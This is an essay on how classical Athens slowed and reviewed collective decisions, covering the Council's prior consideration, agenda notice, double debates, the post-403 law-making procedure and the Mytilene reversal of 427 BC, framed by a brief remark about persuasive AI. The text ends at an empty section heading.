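# Athenian safeguards against hasty collective decisions, and what they offer against persuasive AI

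## How did classical Athens make its decisions?

Classical Athens was a Greek city-state whose adult male citizens governed it in person. From 508 to 322 BC, with two short interruptions, they met in an open-air Assembly to vote on war, treaties, public money and festivals, and sat in large courts to judge lawsuits and political trials. They had no parliament or professional judges, and they filled most public posts by lot. A few hours of speeches could commit the city to a war, so over time the Athenians added procedures that slowed decisions, let another body review them, or let citizens punish misleading speakers. Skilled persuaders could hurry a crowd into a mistake, and AI systems that can argue a case to very large audiences now pose the same problem in a new form.

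### From 508 to 322 BC

Carugati and Ober (2024), in *Democratic Collapse and Recovery in Ancient Athens (413–403)*, count at least 180 years of democracy, beginning in 508 BC, soon after the fall of a tyranny. Victories over Persia in 490 and 480–479 left the Athenians in control of an Aegean empire, whose revenues paid for their fleet and much of their political system. In 431 they began the Peloponnesian War against Sparta. In 415 the Assembly voted with enthusiasm to invade Sicily, and by 413 the expedition had ended in a disaster that may have killed 10,000 Athenians. In 411 oligarchs (supporters of rule by a wealthy few) carried out a campaign of assassinations, then steered an Assembly held away from the city into handing power to a body of Four Hundred, which lasted about four months. A regime of Five Thousand followed, and full democracy returned in 410. Sparta won the war in 404,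 and its soldiers surrounded the Assembly as it set up a second oligarchy, the Thirty. The Thirty put to death at least 1,500 people, according to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise from the school of Aristotle. Exiled democrats beat them in battle and by September 403 had restored the democracy, with an amnesty and revised laws. It lasted about eighty more years, until the Macedonians overthrew it in 322.

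### Who could vote

A voter had to be male, free, at least eighteen and, by the fourth century, the child of two citizen parents. Before enrolling him, the members of his home district, or deme, voted under oath on whether he met these conditions. Women had a kind of citizenship without political rights. Slaves and resident foreigners could not vote. Carugati and Ober estimate that there were up to 50,000 citizens in a population of about 350,000 in the mid-fifth century, and some 30,000 out of perhaps 250,000 a century later. Roughly one inhabitant in eight could therefore vote. This was still a huge electorate by Greek standards. Pritchard (2019), in *The Physical Parameters of Athenian Democracy*, estimates that fourth-century Athens had ten times as many citizens as the average Greek state.

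### The Assembly

The Assembly met on the Pnyx, a hill near the centre of the city, four times in each of the ten periods of the Athenian political year, which made forty regular meetings, plus emergency ones. Hansen (1976), in *How Many Athenians Attended the Ecclesia?*, argued that about 6,000 people usually came, at least in the fourth century, rather than the 2,000 or 3,000 that historians had long supposed. From about 370 BC, a grant of citizenship to a foreigner became valid only if the next meeting confirmed it in a ballot of at least 6,000 voters. We know the names of about sixty people who received such grants between 368 and 322, and there were probably hundreds in all. The Athenians would not have adopted that rule, or kept using it, if 6,000 people rarely came.

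The archaeology is consistent with an attendance of about 6,000. The fifth-century meeting place covered about 2,400 square metres, enough to seat 6,000 people at 0.4 square metres each, and the rebuilding of about 400 BC made room for somewhat more. Even when full, it held only a minority of the citizens.

Fifth-century attendance is less certain. In 411, envoys of the oligarchs claimed that wartime Assemblies had never drawn as many as 5,000 people. A comedy by Aristophanes from 425 shows a lone farmer on an empty Pnyx while everyone else dodges the red-dyed rope that officials used to herd loiterers up from the market. Hansen gives neither source much weight, since the envoys wanted to understate participation in the old democracy and Aristophanes was writing comedy. But turnout evidently worried the Athenians. After the democracy was restored, they began to pay people to attend, at first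 one obol, then two, then three. By the 330s the pay was six obols, or nine for the main meeting of each period.

Meetings opened with a sacrifice, a prayer and a curse on anyone who misled the people. Then the herald asked who wished to speak. After the speeches the citizens voted, nearly always by show of hands. Hansen (1977), in *How Did the Athenian Ecclesia Vote?*, makes a good case that nobody counted the hands. Counting 6,000 of them would have taken at least a quarter of an hour, and a single session could require twenty-five votes, so counting alone would have taken most of the day. Instead, nine chairmen, picked by lot for that day only, judged the majority by eye, much as officials do in the open-air assemblies of some Swiss cantons. The result of a close vote must therefore have depended on the chairmen's impression.

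Time was also short. Two of the four regular meetings in each period had at least nine items on the agenda, and Hansen thinks a meeting usually filled only part of a day. If a meeting lasted six hours, nine items would get an average of forty minutes each, including speeches and votes. Routine business must have gone through quickly, which left more time for the rest, but the meeting could not have debated every question at length.

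### The Council, the officials and the people's court

The main job of the Council of 500 was to prepare this business. Each of the ten tribes, which were artificial divisions of the citizens, supplied fifty members by lot every year. Members had to be at least thirty, and nobody could serve more than twice in his life. The Council met every day except holidays. The fifty members from each tribe took a turn as its standing committee for a tenth of the year, summoning meetings and receiving envoys. One of them, also chosen by lot, held the state seal and the treasury keys for a single night and day. The Assembly could not lawfully vote on a matter that the Council had not considered first.

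The magistrates, who ran the markets, prisons, festivals and public accounts, also mostly got their posts by lot. The Athenians elected their generals, cavalry commanders and a few financial officers, because they thought incompetence in those jobs would be fatal or expensive. All these officials carried out what the Assembly and the laws required, rather than governing in the modern sense, and had to submit their accounts afterwards.

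The people's court was the third large body. Each year 6,000 citizens swore the jurors' oath. On each court day, officials used a lottery designed to be unpredictable to draw panels from them, usually of 201 to 501 men but sometimes of 1,500. No judge instructed the jurors. They heard both sides speak for equal time, measured by a water-clock, and then voted by secret ballot without discussing the case. Officials counted the votes, unlike in the Assembly, and nobody could appeal the verdict.

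One small case shows how business moved between these bodies. Merchants from Citium, in Cyprus, wanted land in Athens for a temple to Aphrodite. In *Athenian Democracy*, Blackwell (2003) reconstructs what happened from an inscription. A councillor moved that the merchants should have a hearing, and the Council sent their request to the next Assembly without a recommendation. In the following period of the political year, Lycurgus, a leading politician, moved in the Assembly that the merchants should have their plot, and the people voted for it. The matter ended there, but any citizen who thought the decree illegal could have prosecuted Lycurgus before the people's court, and a majority of the jurors could have struck the decree down.

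Historians disagree about what it meant for a court to cancel a decree. On the traditional view, the jurors were the people meeting in another place, so the people were changing their own decision. Hansen (2010), in *The Concepts of Demos, Ekklesia, and Dikasterion in Classical Athens*, holds that the court was a separate institution, and that by the fourth century the Athenians regarded it, rather than the Assembly, as the highest authority. Hansen quotes a colleague's remark that practically every later scholar rejects this conclusion, though few agree why. Cammack (2013), in *Rethinking Athenian Democracy*, goes further than Hansen and treats the courts as the most distinctively democratic part of the system. The dispute matters for anyone who wants to borrow from Athens, because court review was a second hearing before much the same audience if the traditional view is right, but a check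 from outside the Assembly if Hansen is.

### Laws and decrees

In the fifth century the Assembly could break a promise it had made the day before. Carugati and Ober point out that no other body checked its power to legislate, nobody systematically collected and filed its decisions, and no clear rule settled which of two conflicting decisions should prevail. They see this as a design flaw that helped bring down the democracy in 411.

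The restored democracy addressed the problem by separating laws from decrees. A law was a permanent rule that applied to everyone, while a decree dealt with a particular person or occasion, or ran for a limited time. The Assembly still passed decrees, but Hansen explains in *Athenian Nomothesia* (1985) that a board of lawmakers passed the laws instead. These lawmakers were ordinary citizens who had sworn the jurors' oath, and they heard speakers for the old law and for the new one, as if at a trial. The proposer of a new law had to post his text in public beforehand. The orator Andocides quoted the rule that ranked laws above decrees: "No decree, whether of the Council or Assembly, shall override a law."

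The rule may not always have held. Aristotle complained in the *Politics* that in democracies decrees had more authority than laws, though Blackwell doubts that this was true of Athens. Politicians did try to skip steps. Demosthenes, the most famous orator of the fourth century, accused a man named Timocrates of bringing a law before the Assembly and having it sent to the lawmakers the next day, without posting it or letting the Council see it.

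The reform also left a large gap in foreign policy, which stayed with the Assembly. The Assembly could still declare war or make an alliance by decree, on a show of hands, even though such a decision could get thousands of people killed. The slowest and most careful procedure covered matters such as the rules for appointing officials.

### What the evidence is, and who wrote it

Much of the best narrative about Athenian democracy comes from men who disliked it. Thucydides, the historian of the Peloponnesian War, was a general whom the Athenians had exiled. In Carugati and Ober's summary, he thought democracy an inferior system, run on the faulty opinions of laymen and held together for a while by the talents of one leader, Pericles. Xenophon, who continued the history from 411, admired Sparta; he is the main source for the trial in 406 of the generals who had won the sea battle of Arginusae.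 The philosophers Plato and Aristotle had their own reasons to distrust majorities. Hansen (in the 2010 article) noticed this bias even in the use of single words. Historians and philosophers often used *demos*, "the people", to mean the common people as opposed to the rich. In inscriptions and public speeches the word almost always means the whole citizen body, and Hansen argues that these texts preserve the democrats' own voice.

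The surviving speeches are flawed evidence too. Speakers in the Assembly and the courts wanted to win, and this shaped how they described their opponents. Scholars also doubt that some of the laws and decrees quoted in the speeches are genuine copies. Inscriptions are harder to fake, but they record decisions, not debates, and scholars still dispute whether the Athenians carved every decree or only some (Lambert 2016).

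The *Constitution of the Athenians* is the nearest thing to a manual of Athenian government. Scholars had only quotations from it until the British Museum bought a papyrus copy, whose discovery *The Times* announced in January 1891. Cammack dates the original to the late 330s BC and, like many scholars, attributes it to one of Aristotle's students. The first forty-one chapters, on earlier history, contain some clear mistakes. The rest describe the system of the author's own day, apparently from first-hand research, and historians trust them much more. Most of what is known about the Council's daily work comes from these later chapters.

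### Why haste and persuasion seemed dangerous

In principle any citizen could address the Assembly, and the politician Aeschines boasted that the herald welcomed a man who worked at a trade as warmly as a general's descendant. But with thousands present and nine items to get through, only a handful of people spoke. Those who spoke regularly were called *rhetores*, which meant politicians as much as orators. Listeners had few ways to test them. Plato has Socrates remark that when the subject was shipbuilding, the Athenians called for shipwrights and laughed any amateur off the platform, but when it was how to govern the city, they would hear a smith or a shoemaker as readily as a rich man. The audience could ask which speakers had built a ship, but it had to judge a proposed war mostly from the speeches.

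The Assembly then voted on the same day, and officials acted on the decision at once. In 427 BC it condemned all the men of Mytilene, a rebel ally, to death. A warship had already left with the order when the voters met again the next day and reversed the decision.

Critics of Athenian democracy blamed bad decisions on the speakers. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, the people were "misled by the demagogues" and made their worst mistakes over the empire in the later fifth century. This claim was common among opponents of democracy, and it comes from the weaker, historical half of the treatise. Yet in the same passage the author approves of moving judicial power from the Council to the people, because small bodies are easier to corrupt than large ones, by money or by influence. The author did not think that having fewer voters was the solution, and neither do Carugati and Ober.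 In their reading, Thucydides' emphasis on foolish voters and one great leader hides the real problem, which was that nothing could stop a bad vote from taking effect.

Critics of the democracy were not alone in worrying about persuasive speakers. The democracy's own ritual included a herald's curse on those who misled the people. Aeschines, addressing an ordinary jury, praised the Areopagus, an old homicide court of former magistrates who served for life. He said that eloquent men lost there and feeble speakers sometimes won because its members relied on their own knowledge and inquiries, implying that ordinary juries were more easily swayed by eloquence.

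Decisions were most rushed in emergencies. One evening in 339 BC, news reached Athens that Philip of Macedon had seized Elateia, a town on the route south. Demosthenes, who told the story years later to defend his own record and had reason to make it vivid, describes the officials leaving their supper, clearing the market stalls and sending for the generals and the trumpeter. At dawn they called the Council together, but the citizens had taken their seats on the hill before it could draw up an agenda. People in the countryside, some of whom faced a round trip of 50 or 60 miles, could hardly have heard in time, and Blackwell concludes that such an Assembly must have consisted mainly of people who lived close to the city.

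## What had to happen before a proposal was put to the vote?

Meetings as rushed as the one after the fall of Elateia were exceptional. Normally a proposal went to the Council, then onto a published agenda, and only then to the Assembly. Demosthenes described this sequence to a jury in 343 BC to contrast the slowness of a democracy with the speed of its enemies. In his account, the Council had to hear the matter and draft a recommendation, and could do so only after due notice. The Assembly then met on a day that the laws allowed, and good advisers still had to defeat opponents who were ignorant or corrupt. Hansen (1977) points out in *How Often Did the Ecclesia Meet?* that Demosthenes did not mention the urgent meetings that could cut this process short.

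### Prior consideration by the Council

Only the *Constitution of the Athenians* plainly states the rule that the Council had to consider a matter before the Assembly voted on it, and it adds that the matter had to be on the standing committee's notice. According to Aldrup-MacDonald's *Athenian Democracy on Paper* (2018), no fifth-century text states the rule outright, though a decree of about 422 BC fits it. That decree required a man named Lampon to show the Council his draft on offerings of olive oil, and the Council to pass it on to the Assembly.

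The standing committee decided what the councillors would discuss each day. If the councillors wanted to act, one of them proposed a draft, and the Council could send the Assembly a finished text to approve. It could also send a question without recommending an answer, as it did for the merchants of Citium. Apollodorus, a councillor, once had the Council ask the Assembly whether surplus money should go to the army or to the festival fund.

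The Council could also do nothing, and then the Assembly might never hear of the matter. After the Thebans crushed a Spartan army at Leuctra in 371, they sent a herald to Athens to ask for further help against Sparta. The councillors, who were meeting on the Acropolis, disliked the news. They gave him no answer about help and did not even invite him to dinner, the normal courtesy, so he went home.

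Fear could also keep a proposal from reaching a vote. Rhodes, in *Public Decision-Making in Herodotus*, recalls that in 479 a councillor named Lycides wanted to put a Persian peace offer before the Assembly, and that the other councillors and some bystanders lynched him. In the last winter of the Peloponnesian War, the Athenians arrested Archestratus for proposing in the Council that Athens accept Sparta's terms, and passed a decree forbidding anyone to make that proposal again. A body that can stop rash motions can also stop unpopular ones, which in both of these cases were proposals for peace.

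As a partial remedy, the Assembly could order the Council to take up a subject. An inscription records that Telemachus, of the deme Acharnae, moved in the Assembly that the Council should prepare a recommendation on honours for a man named Heracleides in time for the next meeting. This kept to the rule but required one more meeting.

Thucydides says little about this preparation. Simon Hornblower suggests that he left the Council out on purpose, to make Athenian decisions look more impulsive than they were. Rhodes agrees that Thucydides omitted the Council but does not accept that motive. Herodotus also ignores the Council unless it did something unusual, and Thucydides never mentions Sparta's council of elders, which was more powerful than the Athenian one. Both historians wrote about the body that took the final decision. Whatever the motive, the best-known accounts of Athenian debates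 begin after the preparation, so they make the process look faster than it was.

### Notice and agenda

Photius, a Byzantine scholar of the ninth century AD, writes that the standing committee published the agenda four days before a meeting, so that people in the countryside could come too. Hansen thinks this is reliable, although no source from the period gives the figure.

The notice listed the subjects for discussion but not the texts of the proposals. Aldrup-MacDonald reasons that the committee wrote it before the Council had met on the matter, so it cannot have contained the Council's draft. A farmer from a distant deme might know that the Assembly would discuss an embassy from Philip, but he would hear the proposal's wording only at the meeting.

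Hansen also argues that the forty meetings a year were a maximum. Most historians had assumed that the Athenians could add emergency sessions whenever they liked, but Demosthenes says that in the spring of 346 no meetings remained, and that the people had therefore given special powers to the Council. That would have been strange if they could simply have met again. On Hansen's view, an urgent meeting used up one of the four that each standing committee was allotted. The historian Edward Harris disagrees, and the two have argued about it since 1986. If Hansen is right, meeting days were scarce, and a politician could gain by using them up.

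### The preliminary vote, amendments and rival drafts

When the Council sent the Assembly a finished draft, the chairmen first asked for a show of hands on whether to accept it as it stood or debate it. In Hansen's reconstruction, a single hand against the draft was enough to open the debate. According to Canevaro's *La délibération démocratique à l'Assemblée athénienne* (2020), most historians follow Hansen on the procedure. The Assembly could hardly have managed a crowded agenda without some such procedure.

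They agree less about how many decrees went through in this way. Rhodes estimated that about half of fourth-century decrees were finished drafts from the Council, which the Assembly probably approved in the preliminary vote. The estimate depends on set phrases in the inscribed decrees. Some open with "resolved by the Council and the people" and still contain the Council's instruction to the chairmen to lay its opinion before the Assembly; others have only "resolved by the people". Hansen reads the phrases similarly. Of the 200 decrees from 403 to 322 that historians have sorted by these phrases, 104 follow the Council's wording and 96 do not. Osborne (2017), in *The Changing Face of Athenian Government (403/2–168/7)*, reports that this rough balance lasted well into the third century, apart from a short oligarchy after 322.

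Lambert has re-examined the decrees of 354 to 321. According to Canevaro, Lambert finds fewer finished drafts than Rhodes did and concludes that the Assembly passed most of its decrees after a debate. Lambert (2017), in *The Selective Inscribing of Laws and Decrees in Late Classical Athens*, also argues that the Athenians carved only some of their decrees, based on a comparison of the inscriptions with the proposals of Demosthenes, which we know mainly from literature. Many of the surviving stones record honours for individuals, which gave people less to argue about than a treaty did. The true share of decrees that passed without debate was therefore probably below one half, and decrees on war and peace are the least likely to have passed that way.

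Once a debate was open, a citizen could amend the draft. The usual formula was "everything else as the Council proposed, but", followed by the change. Pyrrhandros used it to give a foreigner, Epichares, and his descendants the right to own land and a house in Attica. The Assembly could also reject the draft. In 369 the Council recommended that in the new alliance with Sparta, the Spartans should command on land and the Athenians at sea. Cephisodotus gave a speech that persuaded the people to have the whole command change hands every five days instead.

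Scholars disagree about whether a rival proposal had to go through the Council before the Assembly could vote on it. Michael Osborne thinks a citizen could bring an alternative to the Assembly only if he had already submitted it to the Council. Rhodes and Hansen think it was enough that the subject was on the agenda. Aldrup-MacDonald agrees with them, and good evidence supports their view. In 342 the politician Hegesippus reminded the Assembly that it had passed a decree about Philip at the same meeting where Philip's ambassadors spoke. Hegesippus had written the text on the spot in reply to them. He had every reason to flatter his own conduct, but he could hardly have told the voters a story they knew was impossible under their own rules. The stricter rule comes from scholars of the Roman period, who may have had the Roman Senate in mind.

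Prior consideration guaranteed only that the Council had discussed the subject. A speaker could still write a new motion during the meeting, have it read out and get it passed within the hour, without anyone having studied it.

The chairmen were a weak last check. In April 346 Demosthenes was among them when a man named Aleximachus moved that a representative of Cersobleptes, a Thracian king, should swear to the peace with Philip. Demosthenes protested against putting the motion to the vote, but the vote went ahead.

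### Matters that needed 6,000 ballots

The Athenians required more than a show of hands for some decisions, including the second ballot on grants of citizenship. A law that the prosecution cited against Timocrates forbade anyone to propose restoring a disfranchised man's rights, or cancelling a debt to the treasury, until at least 6,000 citizens had given permission by secret ballot. Andocides quoted a similar rule against laws aimed at a single person. Scholars doubt the exact wording of some of these texts, but all these decisions concerned particular people, who might have friends, enemies or money for bribes.

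Since nobody counted hands, a ballot was the only practical way to establish that 6,000 people had taken part. It also protected the voter. The speaker who prosecuted a woman named Neaera for passing as a citizen explained that, for grants of citizenship, officials set out the urns and gave each man his ballot as he came in, before they removed the barriers and let the foreigners enter, so that he could make up his own mind. The timing mattered as much as the secrecy, because each man voted on arrival, before any speech that day, on a question that the Assembly had already debated at an earlier meeting.

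### Debates over two meetings

Some foreign policy questions took two meetings on successive days. The best-known case is from 433 BC. Corcyra (modern Corfu), an island with a large fleet, was at war with Corinth and asked Athens for an alliance, and the Corinthians sent envoys to speak against it. Thucydides, in the *History of the Peloponnesian War* (translated by Charles Forster Smith, 1919), reports that the Athenians leaned towards the Corinthians at the first session but changed their minds at the second.

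The Athenians also changed the terms. A full alliance might have obliged them to attack Corinth if the Corcyraeans asked, and so to break their treaty with Sparta. They therefore agreed only to a defensive alliance, under which each side would help the other if attacked. Thucydides says they did so because they thought war with the Peloponnesians was coming anyway, they did not want Corinth to get the Corcyraean fleet, and the island lay conveniently on the route to Italy and Sicily. They soon sent ten ships to Corcyra.

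The extra day evidently gave the Athenians time to find an option between the two that the envoys had urged. But Thucydides reports no speech from the second session, so we do not know whether a new speaker, a new draft or an evening of conversation made the difference. The second decision was not clearly wiser, since the alliance became one of the grievances that led to the Peloponnesian War two years later.

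The debate of 346 on peace with Philip of Macedon is much better documented but much less clear. The Athenians had been at war with Philip since 357, and their envoys had just come back from his court. Demosthenes, a councillor that year, was in a hurry and had the Council call an Assembly for the eighth of the month, a festival day, in case Philip's envoys had arrived by then. They had not, and the meeting came to nothing. When they arrived, he had the Council fix two meetings for the eighteenth and nineteenth, directly after the theatre festival. Under his decree, anyone could speak on the first day, and on the second the chairmen were to put the proposals to the vote without debate.

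His rival Aeschines later said that these dates were meant to use up the meetings before other Greek cities could send their envoys, so that Athens would make peace alone. The charge is partisan, but it shows that an Athenian jury could understand how a timetable might be used to manipulate a decision. The agenda didn't help people reflect calmly either. Hansen works out from an inscription that on the eighteenth the Assembly dealt with three religious items and a debt to the princes of the Bosporan kingdom on the Black Sea before it reached the peace as item five.

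According to Aeschines, every speaker that day opposed the terms that a politician named Philocrates had proposed and supported a more cautious resolution by Athens' allies. The Assembly adopted Philocrates' terms on the nineteenth.

Two famous trials dealt with what happened in between. In 343 Demosthenes prosecuted Aeschines for his conduct as an envoy to Philip. He told the jury that Aeschines had called the terms disgraceful on the first day, then spoken for them on the second and told the people to ignore talk of their ancestors' battles and trophies. Aeschines answered that this was impossible because Demosthenes' own decree allowed no speeches on the second day. He also said that Demosthenes had shown a witness, Amyntor, a draft of his own that matched Philocrates' proposal. But in 330, while attacking Demosthenes in another case, Aeschines told a different jury that a speech by Demosthenes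 on the nineteenth had got the peace through.

Harris believes Aeschines' alibi of 343 and concludes that nobody spoke on the second day. Hansen (2007), in *Ekklesia Synkletos in Classical Athens*, objects that this infers what people did from what the decree told them to do. Hansen has the better case. Aeschines and Demosthenes each said at some point that the other had spoken on the nineteenth, Demosthenes said that he had spoken himself, and Aeschines' later story contradicts his earlier defence. Antipater, speaking for Philip's envoys, also addressed the Assembly that day. The day meant for voting without speeches probably became a second day of advocacy, this time with a speaker for the foreign power whose offer was being considered.

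There is little evidence to show whether the two meetings were a rule or a habit. In 1977 Hansen concluded that a double debate seems to have been a legal requirement for a peace and probably for other important treaties. The strongest support is a resolution of 346 in which Athens' allies asked the standing committee to announce two meetings "according to the law". The phrase might refer only to the proper way of announcing meetings, but it more naturally refers to a law on double debates. His other examples are weaker. The second meeting on Mytilene was unplanned and followed a change of heart, and Thucydides does not say that any law required the Athenians to meet twice about Corcyra. It is reasonable to treat the double meeting as a rule for peace treaties by 346, and as no more than a practice in 433. Even a general rule for treaties would not have slowed down a vote for war.

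### The slower path for laws after 403

The restored democracy was much more careful with its permanent laws. Canevaro, in *Athenian Constitutionalism*, reconstructs the procedure as follows:

1. The Council put law-making on the agenda, and the Assembly voted on whether to allow proposals for new laws at all.
2. If the vote was favourable, any citizen who wished could propose a law, and had to publicise the text for a month.
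3. At the end of the month the Assembly fixed a date for the lawmakers to meet, and elected advocates to defend any existing law that a new proposal contradicted.
4. The proposer went before a people's court and argued, against those advocates, for the repeal of the old law.
5. The lawmakers met and approved the new law.

A suit could still follow if the proposer had skipped a step or left a conflicting law in force.

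The opening vote was the most unusual part, because nobody had a text to look at. Canevaro thinks the question was whether the people recognised a problem that called for legislation, so a clever speaker could not win the meeting over with a ready-made solution. Proposers then posted their drafts for a month by the statues of the tribal heroes near the market-place, and the clerk read them out in the Assembly. Unlike the notice for a decree, this put the exact wording in front of everyone. Demosthenes said in his speech against a law of Leptines that the purpose was for citizens to hear the drafts many times and examine them at leisure. It was a waiting period in the modern sense, with the text fixed and public throughout.

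The elected advocates argued for the old law, so the city had people whose job was to find objections to the new one. In the Assembly, a bad decree might pass because nobody present had thought of the objection.

Hansen reconstructs the procedure differently. He holds that the Assembly voted on whether to revise the laws every year, on the eleventh day of the first month, whereas Canevaro thinks the opening vote could come whenever the Council put law-making on the agenda. Hansen also holds that the lawmakers heard the old law and the new one. Canevaro thinks a separate court did this and that the lawmakers were a deliberative body, more like the Council or the Assembly, which means that on his account a new law had to win before two bodies instead of one.

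Much of the dispute is about one document, a law on the yearly vote found in the manuscripts of Demosthenes' speech *Against Timocrates*. Litigants had the clerk read laws aloud from sealed copies, so they normally left the texts out of their drafts, and later editors filled some of the gaps, sometimes with invented texts. Canevaro called this one a late forgery in 2013. Hansen (2016) defended it in *The Authenticity of the Law about Nomothesia inserted in Demosthenes Against Timokrates*, describing it as probably the most important document in the speech and also the most controversial. Canevaro answered in 2018, Hansen replied in 2019, and Canevaro's *On Dem. 24.20–23 and the so-called ἐπιχειροτονία τῶν νόμων* (2020) presented new evidence against the document's authenticity.

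The question is still open, but it matters less than the length of the exchange suggests. Demosthenes' own sentences, which neither side regards as forged, contain evidence for the public display, the repeal of conflicting laws and the hearing for the old law. It is still uncertain how often the Athenians could start the process and who made the final decision.

### What the steps cost, and how people got round them

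The political year normally had 354 days and, on Hansen's count, forty meetings, so the Assembly met every nine days on average. An ordinary decree required four days' notice, so it took most of a week at the very least, and often a week or two. Amendments added no time. Sending a subject back to the Council, or waiting for a ballot of 6,000, added another meeting, and a double debate on a treaty added one day. On Canevaro's reconstruction, a new law required notice of the opening vote, a month of display, another Assembly meeting, a day in court and a session of the lawmakers, which can hardly have taken less than five or six weeks.

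In a military emergency the standing committee dropped the four days' notice, as it did in 339, though the Council still had to meet first. Hansen suspects that each committee kept one of its four Assembly meetings in reserve for emergencies until late in its term. Historians can date 63 meetings from inscriptions. More than a third of those in ordinary years, and more than two-fifths of those in years with an extra month, fell in the last quarter of the term, compared with the quarter expected from an even spread. Many of the dates depend on restored texts, so he treats the pattern as only suggestive.

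When no Assembly meetings were left, the Council acted alone. Two weeks after the peace vote of 346, Demosthenes carried a decree in the Council that the envoys should leave at once to take Philip's oath. This was legitimate because the people had authorised the Council to act. It was a different matter in 396, when a man called Demaenetus took a warship from Athens to join Conon, an admiral fighting the Spartans. According to a fragmentary history of the period, people said he had first conferred with the Council in secret. When news of the voyage caused an uproar, the Council summoned the Assembly and pretended to know nothing about it.

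Law-making had no emergency procedure of this kind, so a politician who wanted a law passed quickly needed a pretext. According to Demosthenes, Timocrates used the Panathenaea, the city's great summer festival, to get his law before the lawmakers within a day. An ally persuaded the Assembly that the festival urgently needed money, but when the lawmakers met, Timocrates proposed an unrelated law about debtors to the state.

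## Could the Assembly change its mind?

If a rash proposal got past the Council and through the Assembly, the Athenians could still undo it by voting again. In *Anapsephisis in Fifth-Century Athens*, Dover (1955) named this practice after a Greek verb meaning to put to a second vote an issue the people have already decided. Dover includes both a second vote on the same motion and a vote on a new motion to annul a decree that a named man had carried. The double debate on a peace treaty was scheduled, but a second vote of this kind took place only if somebody asked for it and the officials agreed. The two best-documented attempts came in 427 BC, when a second vote saved most of a city, and in 415, when a request for one led to a larger disaster.

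### Mytilene, 427 BC

Mytilene, on the island of Lesbos, was one of the few allies of Athens that still had its own warships. In 428 it revolted and asked Sparta for help. Harris (2013), in *How to Address the Athenian Assembly*, traces the revolt to the wealthier citizens. Salaethus, the Spartan who led the defence, gave the ordinary people heavy armour only when he realised that a relief fleet would not come in time. They then stopped obeying the officials and threatened to make their own terms with Athens unless the government shared out the grain. The government surrendered on terms that let the Athenians do as they wished with the city but allowed the Mytilenians to send envoys to plead before the Assembly.

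The Athenian general Paches sent Salaethus to Athens along with the Mytilenians he thought most responsible for the revolt. The Athenians killed Salaethus at once. Thucydides writes in *The Mitylenian Debate* that they then decided "in the fury of the moment" to kill every adult man in Mytilene and enslave the women and children. They were angriest that a Peloponnesian fleet had dared to cross the Aegean to help the rebels, which they took as proof that the revolt was long planned. They sent a warship with orders for Paches to carry out the sentence without delay.

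By the next morning many Athenians thought it cruel to condemn a whole city for what some of its people had done. The Mytilenian envoys noticed this, and they and their Athenian supporters asked the officials to put the question again. The officials agreed readily because they could see that most citizens wanted to reconsider, and they called another Assembly at once.

Cleon, who had persuaded the Assembly to pass the first decree and had more influence with the people than any other politician, spoke against reopening it. Thucydides wrote the speeches in his history himself, so they are better evidence of the arguments a well-informed contemporary found plausible than of what the two speakers said.

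Cleon argued that a city that keeps revising its decisions cannot rule an empire. Its subjects, he said, obey because it is strong, and pity only endangers it. He said that bad laws that never change are better for a city than good laws without authority, and that ordinary men, who do not think themselves cleverer than the laws, usually govern better than gifted ones. In his view, delay helped the guilty, because the injured party's anger cooled before he pursued them. He claimed that anyone who argued that the people had not really settled the matter was either too proud of his own rhetoric or bribed.

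Cleon also blamed the audience. He said the Athenians went to speeches as they would to a show, judged a plan by the wit of the man who recommended it, and trusted a clever account of an event over what they had seen for themselves. He called them "very slaves to the pleasure of the ear". This was a perceptive description of a crowd that a good speaker can manipulate, but Cleon was using it to stop the Athenians from reconsidering.

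Diodotus, who had also opposed the first decree, answered him. He had no complaint against the people who had reopened the case, and he called haste and passion the two things most opposed to good counsel. Speech was the only way to consider an uncertain future, he said, so anyone who objected to it was either stupid or had something to gain. He thought it worse still to accuse opponents of taking money. An accused speaker remained under suspicion even if he won, and if he lost, people thought him both foolish and dishonest. Good advisers would therefore be afraid to speak. Diodotus argued that because the Athenians distrusted plain good advice as much as bad, even the best adviser had to lie to be believed.

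He also complained that speakers had to answer for their advice while voters were not accountable. When a policy failed, the people punished the man who had proposed it but not themselves, his "numerous companions in error". He thought voters would judge more calmly if they and the speakers suffered equally.

Diodotus then turned from guilt to advantage. He argued that states had made their penalties harsher over time, yet people still broke the law because hope and desire led them to believe they would succeed. Cities were even more prone to this, since each man in a crowd overrates his own strength. A rebel city that expected a massacre even if it surrendered would hold out to the end, and Athens would pay for a long siege and win a ruin that yielded no revenue. Cleon had also warned about ruined towns, but he thought leniency would cause them by encouraging more revolts. Diodotus added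 that the common people in the allied cities were friendly to Athens. If the Athenians killed those at Mytilene, the common people elsewhere would side with their own oligarchs in the next revolt.

Harris shows how much of Cleon's speech came from the law courts. Cleon used the technical verb for bringing a prosecution, appealed to the victim's anger, told his hearers to refuse pity, insisted that the offence was deliberate, and ended by asking for a punishment that would deter others, as prosecutors did. Diodotus objected that the Athenians were sitting in a political assembly, not a court. Harris disagrees with the many scholars who say that Diodotus argued only from advantage, because Diodotus also said that it would be a crime to kill the people who had surrendered the town, since they were benefactors of Athens. The Assembly regularly passed decrees honouring foreign benefactors, so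 it was used to giving this kind of justice.

Cleon's objection to reopening the debate would have been stronger in a court, because a court judges a past act and people have good reason to want its verdict to be final. An assembly chooses a policy, and there is much less reason to stick to a policy that looks worse the next morning.

Thucydides' own view of the two speakers is harder to determine. *The Mytilene Debate* (2002) takes up the rhetoric scholar Michael Leff's view that the episode is about the proper conduct of public argument, but adds that its ambiguities leave the reader guessing at Thucydides' intention. Diodotus, for example, hinted that Cleon had a corrupt motive and then almost immediately condemned speakers who accuse their opponents of taking money. He also told the Assembly that honest advisers have to lie, which gave it some reason to doubt him.

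The show of hands was almost equal, and Diodotus's motion carried. Thousands of lives had depended on the chairmen's impression of a close vote.

A second ship set out about a day and a night behind the first. The Mytilenian envoys supplied wine and barley, and promised the crew great rewards if they arrived in time. The men ate at their oars and took turns sleeping. They met no contrary wind, and the first crew was in no hurry to deliver such an order. Paches had just read the decree and was preparing to carry it out when the second ship came in. No rule had suspended the first decree while the people reconsidered it, so their change of mind took effect only because the envoys' support and good weather helped the second ship arrive in time.

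Diodotus had asked for a calm trial of the men whom Paches had sent to Athens, but Thucydides mentions no trial. On Cleon's motion, the Athenians executed them, more than a thousand in all. They also pulled down the walls of Mytilene, took its fleet, and divided most of the island's farmland into 3,000 plots. They reserved 300 plots for the gods and gave the rest to Athenians, who received rent from the Lesbians of two minae a year for each plot. *The time a second referendum saved thousands of lives* (2018), an article in the British magazine Prospect, uses Mytilene to argue for second referendums but does not mention the thousand executions.

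### What had changed overnight

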